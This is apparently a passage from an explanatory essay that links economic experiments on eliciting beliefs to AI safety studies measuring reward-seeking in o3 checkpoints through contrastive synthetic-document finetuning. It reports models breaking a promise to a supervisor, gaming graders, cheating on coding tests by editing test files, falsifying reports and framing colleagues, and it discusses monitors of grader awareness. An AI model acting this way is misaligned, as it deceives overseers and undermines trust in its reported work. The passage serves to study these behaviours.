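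The students' stated beliefs differed greatly from those of fictitious play, which averages all the opponent's past moves, so its probabilities soon settle down. The students' probabilities moved by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next. They differed from the fictitious-play probabilities by about 25 points on average, and the gap did not shrink over the 60 rounds.

The students' moves were the best reply to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for fictitious-play beliefs and 50% for random choice. This is a demanding test, because quite different beliefs often have the same best reply. For example, the row player's best reply is Green whenever the chance that the column player picks Green is above 40%.

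Nyarko and Schotter then compared several learning models by their average squared error, which is 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50%. They also ran a version in which students played a randomly chosen opponent each round.

| Model | Error, same opponent | Error, random opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief learning, stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Belief learning, fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 |
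| Choice reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 |

The comparison somewhat favours the stated-belief model, because it uses a report the student made moments before choosing, while the other models use only the history of play. When Nyarko and Schotter replaced the reports with a weighted history of the opponent's moves, the error with the same opponent rose to 0.206, slightly higher than EWA's.

They also found that choices alone gave a misleading picture of how much weight the students gave to old moves. In weighted fictitious play, the multipliers estimated from choices centred on 0, where only the last move counts. The multipliers that best matched the students' stated beliefs clustered around 1, where old moves count as much as new ones, although even these matched poorly.

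Students earned an average of $4.26 for their predictions but would have earned $4.43 by reporting fictitious-play beliefs, which is hard to explain if their stated beliefs were simply their best forecasts. The payment formula penalises forecasts that jump around, and the stated beliefs did better under a formula that does not square the errors. Players may also have chosen a move first and then written down a belief to justify it. Nyarko and Schotter could show that players were not choosing by fictitious play and then justifying those choices, but another hidden rule could have produced the same pattern. Stated beliefs would then predict choices well without causing them.

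### When the question changes the play

Having to predict an opponent may make a player think about the opponent more carefully. To check for this, Nyarko and Schotter had 26 other students play without stating beliefs. These students' moves were the best reply to fictitious-play beliefs 59% of the time, compared with 55% for students who stated beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter judged the difference unimportant, although one of their two overall tests for a change in behaviour gave a p-value of 0.0145, which would normally count as evidence of a change.

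Rutström and Wilcox designed an experiment to detect such an effect. Pairs of students played this game for 36 rounds, with each point worth 20 cents.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The experiment used lopsided payoffs for the row player because simulations showed that this would help reveal a change in how people learn. In the last third of the rounds, the row players' moves would distinguish a belief learner from a choice-reinforcement learner 85% of the time, compared with 5% if the payoff of 19 were 1 instead.

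In 40 pairs, the players did not state beliefs. In 46 pairs, they stated probabilities and were paid for accuracy with the same kind of formula as Nyarko and Schotter's. In another 46 pairs, they guessed their partner's next move, with no reward.

Paid predictions changed how row players behaved. The clearest sign was that their use of Up changed differently between the first 12 rounds and the last 12 (p = 0.027). Column players, whose payoffs were not lopsided, showed no significant effect. Unpaid guessing made no significant difference compared with not asking, but a guess gives much less information about a belief than a probability does. Rachel Croson had also found effects in other games, even from unpaid guesses.

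A learning model fitted to the row players' moves suggests that those who made no predictions began as if they expected Left 89% of the time, while those who made paid predictions began as if they expected it 45% of the time. Column players actually chose Left in 40% and 35% of first rounds, respectively. Without predictions, row players' inferred beliefs took perhaps 20 rounds to become as accurate. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the $3.80 prize draws people towards Up almost automatically, and that having to make a prediction reminds them that the column player has a strong reason to avoid Left.

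Stated beliefs also predicted choices no better than beliefs that a flexible model inferred from the history of play. The average correlation with the row players' moves was 0.21 for stated beliefs and 0.29 for inferred ones, though the difference was only weakly significant. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that people may not be fully aware of the beliefs they act on. If so, players who are asked for their beliefs have to estimate them, much as the researcher does.

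Manski's argument could hold even if stated beliefs are not the best predictors, but it requires measuring beliefs independently of play, and these results show that measuring them can change the play. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the effect is limited to games where a tempting option conflicts with careful thought, but a researcher can't always tell in advance which games those are.

### Changing beliefs and leaving payoffs alone

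Researchers can avoid asking players what they believe if they find something that affects a player's beliefs but not the player's payoffs. The assumption that it has no direct effect on payoffs is called an exclusion restriction. The supply and demand example relied on one too, because buyers' incomes shifted the demand curve but not the supply curve.

Aguirregabiria and Xie apply the idea to an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 25 students played as the row player and 25 as the column player. Each player chose between two moves, labelled here as heads and tails. In all three versions of the game, the column player received 80 cents if the moves differed and 40 cents if they matched. Only the row player's prize for a match on heads changed, so if the column players behaved differently between versions, it was because they expected the row players to behave differently.

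| | Original prize | Prize raised to 320 cents | Prize cut to 44 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row players who chose tails | 52% | 4% | 92% |
| Column players who chose tails | 52% | 84% | 20% |
| Column's log-odds of tails | 0.08 | 1.66 | −1.39 |

Suppose the column player's choices follow a logit rule. Their log-odds of choosing tails are then

*w* × (1 − 2 × *B*)

where *B* is their belief that the row player will choose tails, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the chance of winning 80 cents rather than 40. Since *w* is the same in every version, it cancels out when we divide one change in log-odds by another:

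(−1.39 − 0.08) / (1.66 − 0.08) = −0.93

This ratio depends only on beliefs. If the column players correctly predicted what the row players would do, it should equal the ratio calculated from the row players' actual choices, which is (92 − 52) / (4 − 52) = −0.83. The two ratios are close, and Aguirregabiria and Xie's formal tests found no evidence that the column players' beliefs were wrong. But with 25 people in each role, the tests could easily miss a moderate error.

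The ratio still leaves the original problem partly unsolved. Both of these explanations reproduce the column players' choices exactly:

| Value of *w* | Belief in tails, original prize | Prize raised | Prize cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 48% | 4% | 89% |
| 3.6 | 49% | 27% | 69% |

In the first explanation, column players care moderately about winning and expect the row player to react strongly to the new prizes. In the second, they care twice as much and expect a weaker reaction. To choose between such explanations, Aguirregabiria and Xie have to assume that beliefs are correct in one version of the game, or in two versions if the payoffs are less symmetrical.

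The row players' choices don't show what they believed, because their own payoffs changed. When the prize was 320 cents, they may have chosen heads because they expected the column player to choose heads too, or because even a small chance of 320 cents was worth taking.

An experimenter can also change payoffs without changing beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Xie propose giving players a bonus for one move, whatever the opponent does, and keeping its size secret from the opponent. The bonus that makes players choose each move equally often shows the difference in expected value between the two moves before the bonus. This removes the need to assume a logit rule, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from beliefs.

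Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find an exclusion restriction in existing data. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) studied retail chains deciding where to open stores. It assumed that a rival's stores from last year do not directly affect a chain's profit this year. Those stores can still affect what the chain expects, because a rival that has already paid to open a store is more likely to be there this year.

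They also assumed that chains predict correctly in markets near the rival's existing stores, and left beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted. They found significant evidence of wrong beliefs. Assuming correct beliefs everywhere would have led them to underestimate how much competition mattered to the chains.

### What each strategy assumes

To learn why the proposer in an ultimatum game offers half, a researcher could ask the proposer, change the proposer's beliefs, or restrict what those beliefs can be.

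A researcher can ask the proposer how likely the other player is to accept $2. The researcher must assume that the proposer acts on the stated belief, and that being asked doesn't change the offer.

The researcher could shift the belief by announcing that the other player has to accept any offer. If the proposer still offers half, fear of rejection can't be the reason. This method assumes that the announcement changes only *p*, but *k* might change too, because the proposer may feel a greater duty to someone who can't refuse. Researchers can use the same strategy with language models by changing what a model believes about its grader.

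Restricting beliefs usually means assuming they are correct. If people actually accept $2 in 70% of cases, the researcher would set *p* to 0.7 and conclude that *k* is above 0.86. But if the proposer wrongly put the chance at 50%, they might care only about money, and the researcher would have mistaken their error for a concern for fairness.

Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, describe a milder version that assumes correct beliefs in only part of the data. A researcher could assume that experienced proposers know the acceptance rate, estimate how much they care about fairness, and use that estimate to infer what beginners expect. This works only if beginners care about fairness as much as experienced proposers do.

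## Testing what successive checkpoints aim at

Economists can separate beliefs from preferences by changing what a player expects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this strategy to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They changed what each checkpoint believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour shifted to match. If later checkpoints shift more, training may have changed what the model aims at, how well it remembers or applies a new belief, or both.

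### Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader

A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave differently when both believe that the grader rewards something else, because only the reward-seeker has a reason to change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards causally affect its behaviour.

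They use "grader" broadly, to include a program that scores test answers or a monitor that checks a model's behavior after release. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies by task. A model might think about graders when a coding problem resembles its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might consider faking its test results and decide against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward, even though its code is exactly what the developers wanted.

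### Why a statement in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to change a model's belief would be to state the new fact in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also included stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

However, capable models often recognise this kind of prompt as a test. In one example, a model appeared loyal to users because it sided with them against the grader described in the prompt, but it did so because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that choice. Another model decided that the stated preference was a trap.

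Højmark and colleagues wanted to test preferences that no model would already associate with its grader, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about how to write loops. A model that read about such a rule in a prompt would probably doubt that the rule existed.

### Teaching a belief through documents

Synthetic document finetuning teaches a model the false fact through training instead of the prompt. The training documents come from an imaginary world in which the fact is true, and the model learns to predict their next word, as in the first stage of training. Højmark and colleagues wrote a description of each imaginary world, and a language model extracted individual facts from it and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One document claimed that solutions in a certain style passed 96% of the grader's quality checks.

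The facts concerned three choices in the programming language Python:

- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension, or with a longer loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping as soon as something goes wrong

These are mostly matters of taste, so a model has little reason of its own to switch. The documents described only what the grader or another party preferred. They never showed an AI model adopting a style. If they had, the trained model could have copied that behaviour without caring who rewarded it.

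In early attempts, models could answer direct questions about the documents but often ignored them while coding. Højmark and colleagues then dropped two parts of the standard recipe that discourage a model from bringing up newly learned facts in unrelated situations. The models still rarely mentioned the facts on some tasks.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model starts using them more. It may be trying to get a higher score from the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Or reading thousands of documents about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to use them.

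The second possibility, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer, spoiled their first experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties shifted by roughly the same amount, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom each model was trying to please.

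The solution was to set two parties against each other and train two copies of the model. The first copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The second learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model had a general preference for comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero if the documents had merely reminded the model of comprehensions, because both copies read about them equally often. If the model followed users, the gap would be negative.

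Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually subtract log-odds instead. In the example, the difference is ln(80/20) − ln(50/50), or about 1.4. A copy that used comprehensions in all 300 answers would have infinite log-odds, so they add one imaginary answer with comprehensions and one without, and count 301 out of 302.

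### Models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues built three models that each tried to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and placed it in simulated workplaces where the three parties wanted different things. For each model, they told gpt-oss-120b to side with one party and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and trained gpt-oss-120b on the rewritten runs.

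On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the right party in every case. For example, the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 points more often when they would please the grader and loops would please users than in the reverse case. The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing model matched the grader's preferences slightly more often than users'. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader from the start and the training did move it towards users on all four sets of tasks. This suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than its sign.

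The documents changed more than the same models' beliefs. They also unintentionally weakened each model's preference for its own party. On conflicts unrelated to coding style, each model sided with its own party about 70% of the time before finetuning on the documents and 37% to 46% of the time afterward. It still chose its own party about three times as often as either rival.

Redwood Research provided a more independent test with two models it had trained on coding problems graded only by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for comprehensions on short Python problems and averaged it over the grader's three opponents.

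| Model | Gap before training that led to cheating | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures fit Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than one trick.

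### Four checkpoints of o3

The o3 checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at improving capabilities and had received no safety training. The experiment compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The law was a control that the model had little reason to care about while coding. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two opposite sets of beliefs.

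Højmark and colleagues then gave each copy 14 kinds of coding task. They had used four of these in the earlier tests. In the other ten, the model wrote code while facing a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor. They expected these ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. They scored only the style of the code, not what the model decided to do.

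Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents. The estimated probability of growth rounded to 1.000 in each case. In the three pairs without the grader, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. The probability of growth was 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.98 for users against EU law and 0.84 for leadership against EU law. These are probabilities that a gap grew at all, so even 0.98 is compatible with a very small change.

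The trend varied across tasks. On short Python problems, the probability that the gap grew was 1.000 against every opponent. On a set of standard programming exercises, it was only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank (the probability that it grew was 0.17). Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

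These probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not in the finetuning, since the researchers trained each copy only once. In an earlier check, they finetuned a smaller model five times, and its final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably differ more. All four checkpoints also came from a single reinforcement-learning run, and another run might have gone differently.

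### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty as the topic. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

The model then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could therefore finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, with each rate based on about 300 runs.

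| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint may have already assumed that finishing was what counted. Its written reasoning in one run supports this, although Højmark and colleagues picked the example for its clarity. The model wrote that the leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure, then noted that its responses were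 usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke the promise.

After the finetuning, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies is useful because that effect should influence both.

The task closely resembled situations described in the documents, which could have made the beliefs unusually easy to apply. But the late checkpoint also had the larger gap in a second test, where the model could avoid serious consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. Neither test included a pair of parties without the grader, so the evidence that the change is specific to the grader comes from the coding styles.

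### A change of aim or a better use of beliefs?

The gap can grow without any change in aim if later checkpoints use the documents better. Later checkpoints don't seem to have learned the documents better, since all four checkpoints answered direct questions about them accurately. But the late checkpoint brought up the documents more often while working. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

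This could matter a great deal. For example, a model might always follow the grader when it remembers the documents, and otherwise use comprehensions half the time. The gap would be 1 point if it remembers them in 1% of its answers and 11 points if it remembers them in 11%, even though its aim is the same.

The late checkpoint also confused the parties less often. On one task, the share of mentions that matched the party with the right style rose from 75% to 95%. A model that always tried to follow the grader but confused the two parties 25% of the time would have a gap of 75 − 25 = 50 points. If it confused them 5% of the time, the gap would be 95 − 5 = 90 points.

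To check both explanations, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew in all three pairs that included the grader. The probability of growth was at least 0.997 for each of these pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the others. This is their most useful check, but it relies on few answers. On each of the ten added tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, and on several none did. The early answers that did qualify may also be unusual.

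An answer could qualify by recalling only one party's preference. In one published example, a late checkpoint mentioned that the grader preferred single quotation marks, but not that the leadership preferred double ones, and used single. If it had failed to recall the leadership's preference, it wasn't choosing between the two. A rising gap could therefore partly reflect a change in which preferences the model recalls. That would still count as reward-seeking, defined as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, but it differs from giving more weight to the grader's preference when the model recalls both.

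Højmark and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- **Longer reasoning.** Later checkpoints tend to reason for longer, but the trend reappeared when they compared answers of similar length.
- **The log-odds scale.** The gap also grew when measured in percentage points.
- **Believability.** Long experience of reinforcement learning might make it seem more plausible that a grader cares about quotation marks. When asked how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than the early one, by similar amounts for every party. This is weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how far it absorbed a claim.
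- **Closeness to coding.** A better programmer might associate code with graders more than with company leaders. The trend also held across the dilemmas, which are less like routine programming. A sharper test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, but the researchers haven't run it.

The pairs without the grader also rule out the explanation that the late checkpoint obeys any party more readily. They don't rule out a proportional effect. Suppose the gap is the product of how strongly a model prefers one party to another and how readily it acts on that preference. The numbers below are invented.

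| Pair | Strength of preference | Gap if readiness is 1 | Gap if readiness is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader against users | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Users against leadership | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The model's preferences stay the same throughout, yet the gap with the grader rises steeply while the other gap hardly changes, much as in the o3 results. Learning speed and payoff gap presented the same difficulty, because only their product affected behaviour. For readiness to explain the promise experiment entirely, it would have to be more than five times as high in the late checkpoint as in the early one. That seems like a lot, but reinforcement learning is meant to make models better at acting on what they know.

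Researchers could help separate the two explanations by training an early and a late checkpoint to please users, as Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b. If the late checkpoint then had a much larger gap in the users' favour, the checkpoints would differ in how readily they act on a preference. If the gaps were similar, a stronger pull from the grader would be the better explanation for o3. The training would have to instil the preference equally well in both checkpoints, which would also need checking.

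### What a larger gap leaves open

Even if the late checkpoint does care more about its grader, the gap doesn't show why. The model could be a terminal reward-seeker, which wants approval for its own sake, or an instrumental one, like the schemers described earlier, which wants it for some further purpose. An instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that had lost its power over it. Under oversight, though, the two look alike, so Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish them and don't claim to.

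According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who heard about o3's reasoning at the end of this run commonly said it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so less worrying. Such a model would want reward for its own sake, and only on its current task. A large grader gap fits that description, but it fits a model with longer-term plans equally well.

The comparison also covers only the parties in the documents. A model might care more about something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, than about any of the four. Most of the tasks were short and simple, whereas the greatest concern is long projects with little supervision. Højmark and colleagues add that differences between the documents, such as how believable each party seems, could bias the size of a gap but not its change between checkpoints. That holds only if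 all checkpoints respond equally to those differences. If the grader's documents were slightly more persuasive, a checkpoint that responded more strongly to documents in general would lean further towards the grader.

The method may also stop working. On the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because no one has yet trained models to be suspicious of false documents. One of the researchers replied that such documents might fail on future models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that even current models could probably learn to detect them.

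### Reasoning traces and internal activity

Finetuning dozens of copies is a lot of work, and other signs that a model is thinking about its grader are easier to check. One is metagaming, the speculation about evaluation mentioned earlier. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it increased over the same o3 run. Their definition covers only oversight outside the story of the task, so a model can seek reward without metagaming if it responds to a grader within the story.

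Written reasoning doesn't reliably match behaviour either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written discussion of graders. Both measures were nearly the same for the two checkpoints, so neither would have revealed the change seen in the document experiments.

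Other researchers look in a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of a grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, on tasks whose prompts didn't mention grading. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model distinguished internally between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew over training.

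A monitor of this kind may detect a thought that has no influence on behaviour. Anthropic tested whether grader awareness influenced Fable 5's behaviour by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it while the model worked. According to passages from the system card quoted in the forum discussion, the model then showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage, and its reward fell. The patterns therefore did affect behaviour, but mostly style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. It judged that most of the awareness was a passive belief that a grader would score the work, though in some cases the model seemed to be acting deliberately to satisfy the grader.

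Suppressing a model's awareness of graders can show that thinking about them affects its behavior, but not why. If a model writes fewer comments in its code when it stops thinking about graders, it may have been writing them to please a grader, or thinking about graders may just have made it more careful. Changing the model's beliefs about what graders reward can separate these explanations. If one copy believes that graders reward comments and another believes that graders penalize them, a model that was only being careful would have no reason to add comments in the first case and remove them in the second.

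### The result on Olmo 3

OpenAI's checkpoints aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment, but Ai2 released its *Olmo 3* (2025) family of open models with a record of the whole training process. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), vigji reports applying the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear, and vigji answers the title's question with "No".

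One possible reason is that Olmo 3 did not become more reward-seeking. Its reinforcement learning was probably smaller in scale than o3's, and might not have included as many tasks where guessing the grader's criteria increases reward. The earlier Kimi K2.5 result also shows that models can differ greatly, since that model's gap rose to only 15 points even after it had learned to cheat.

Olmo 3 had also been through other training first. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often the model said it might be in a test. It did so in about 1% of answers during pretraining. The rate rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. If the versions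 that vigji tested followed the same pattern, Olmo 3 became more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to follow its grader.

The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the recipe doesn't suit that model. A smaller model might recall the documents too rarely while coding, or might have a less definite concept of its grader. These explanations are inferences from the limits of the original study, and they lead to different predictions. If the recipe is at fault, it should also fail on a copy of Olmo 3 trained to please its grader. If it works on that copy but still finds no change between the ordinary versions, the null result would be much stronger evidence about Olmo 3.

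Two days after vigji's post, Meinke, who supervised the original study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The evidence from contrastive documents is narrower than this claim. It comes from one production training run in which sensitivity to the grader rose, two models whose training taught them to cheat, and an open model that showed no rise.

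## Whether an objective seen during training lasts

Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 checkpoint was more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about its grader, but that result describes one saved copy of the model. More training might strengthen the sensitivity or remove it, and the released model might act on it only in tasks like the ones in the tests. A developer who predicts a released model's behaviour from a checkpoint is therefore claiming that the checkpoint has the objective, that further training will keep it, and that the model will act on it in new situations. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the other two.

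### Slow learning that looks like a preference

Economists can watch volunteers for only a short time, so they also have to guess how behaviour would continue. Roth and Erev simulated several versions of their learning rule that lead players to different long-run behaviour. Besides adding experimentation and forgetting, as described earlier, they tried a cutoff that permanently removes an action once its probability falls below 1%.

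While behaviour was still changing quickly, these versions made similar predictions, which resembled what volunteers did. Their predictions diverged only in the ultimatum game, after a very long time. With the cutoff, simulated players settled far from the standard prediction that the proposer takes nearly everything. With experimentation and forgetting, they stayed away from that prediction for a long time before beginning to approach it. Roth and Erev ran some of these simulations for a million rounds, but their volunteers had played ten, which is far too few to choose between the versions.

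A small calculation with the basic rule shows why learning is so slow in this game. A responder can accept or reject a demand for 9 out of 10, and starts with a propensity of 5 for each option. The responder gets 1 for accepting and nothing for rejecting, so only the propensity to accept ever increases. The last column is based on the assumption that proposers make this demand in one round out of ten.

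| Demands for 9 faced so far | Chance of accepting the next one | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 52% | 10 |
| 16 | 75% | 160 |
| 51 | 90% | 510 |
| 513 | 99% | 5,130 |

This responder has no settled taste for fairness and would eventually accept almost any offer. But an experimenter who stopped after ten rounds would see the responder rejecting about half of these offers and hardly changing, which is also how someone with a settled taste for fairness would behave.

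Whether the responder gets that far depends on the proposers, who make large demands less often as responders reject them. The responder keeps learning if proposers keep experimenting, but if the probability of demanding 9 drops below the cutoff, the responder never faces that demand again and stays at whatever acceptance rate it had reached.

By analogy, when a language model's behaviour stops changing during training, the behaviour may have settled, or training may rarely include the situations that would change it. Developers could find out by adding more of those situations. If the behaviour then starts to change, it had not settled.

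### Forecasting from early checkpoints

Parts of a training run are predictable. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The weights form large tables of numbers, so the change between two checkpoints is also a set of tables. Each of these tables is a sum of simpler ones, made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, but a simple one of that size takes only 2,000 to describe.

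For each table of weights, Cai and colleagues kept only the largest simple component of the change made by training, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained model's performance on reasoning problems such as competition mathematics. It recovered slightly less at early checkpoints, perhaps because the direction of the updates had not yet stabilized.

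The main component also moved in nearly a straight line during training, so Cai and colleagues could forecast its later state with an average error below 5%. By jumping ahead to the predicted weights, they cut training to as little as 40% of its usual length and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Neither pattern appeared when they trained models to imitate example answers.

These forecasts concern skill. Cai and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right answer, but a model that aims at correct answers can score the same as one that aims at its grader's approval. The parts of the change that the forecasts left out might matter little for mathematics but a lot for how the model treats its grader. Researchers could check this by extrapolating from an early checkpoint to predict a late one. They would then give the predicted and real late checkpoints the same contrastive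 documents about graders and compare the resulting gaps in behavior.

A straight line also can't anticipate a behaviour that has not yet started, such as the late switch to cheating in Geodesic's simulations.

### Misalignment that arrived with cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed an abrupt change of this kind in a language model. They taught the model about ways to cheat on coding tests, through documents or in its prompt, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave much more in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Someone testing checkpoints from before that point would have had little warning of the change.

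MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that safety training had removed the problem.

Three measures did work: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model then still learned to cheat, but it generalised much less to other misbehaviour. So what a model learns from a reward can depend on how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour.

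### Weaker results in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to repeat it with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The programming problems they used allowed three cheats, such as ending the program before it could fail the tests.

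When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In a second version, the researchers instead trained the models on about 70,000 documents describing the cheats, and only the Olmo models then learned to cheat. The table shows how often they then misbehaved, on average over six tests and in a test of whether a model would frame a colleague.

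| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

One test, framing a colleague, accounts for most of these averages. It contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the first run of the smaller model. The two runs of that model used the same recipe but differed by 26 points on this test, so a single run would have been unreliable evidence of what the recipe does.

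Cheating is also less clearly the cause of the misbehaviour in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. The larger Olmo model and the larger gpt-oss model became more misaligned from training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same problems with the cheats disabled, and the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misalignment.

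Cheating did not always last. One run of the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped, and some models forgot how to cheat and then learned it again. For all but one run, Golechha and colleagues tested the checkpoint from just after cheating peaked. That is a reasonable way to look for misalignment that comes with cheating, but it doesn't show how much of it would remain at the end of the run.

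A model could also keep the habit while its written reasoning suggested the habit had gone. When Golechha and colleagues penalised models for drifting from their starting point, some still cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These models showed less misalignment in other tests than models that reasoned openly about cheating. The researchers suspect that these models had memorised the cheat and no longer had to think about it.

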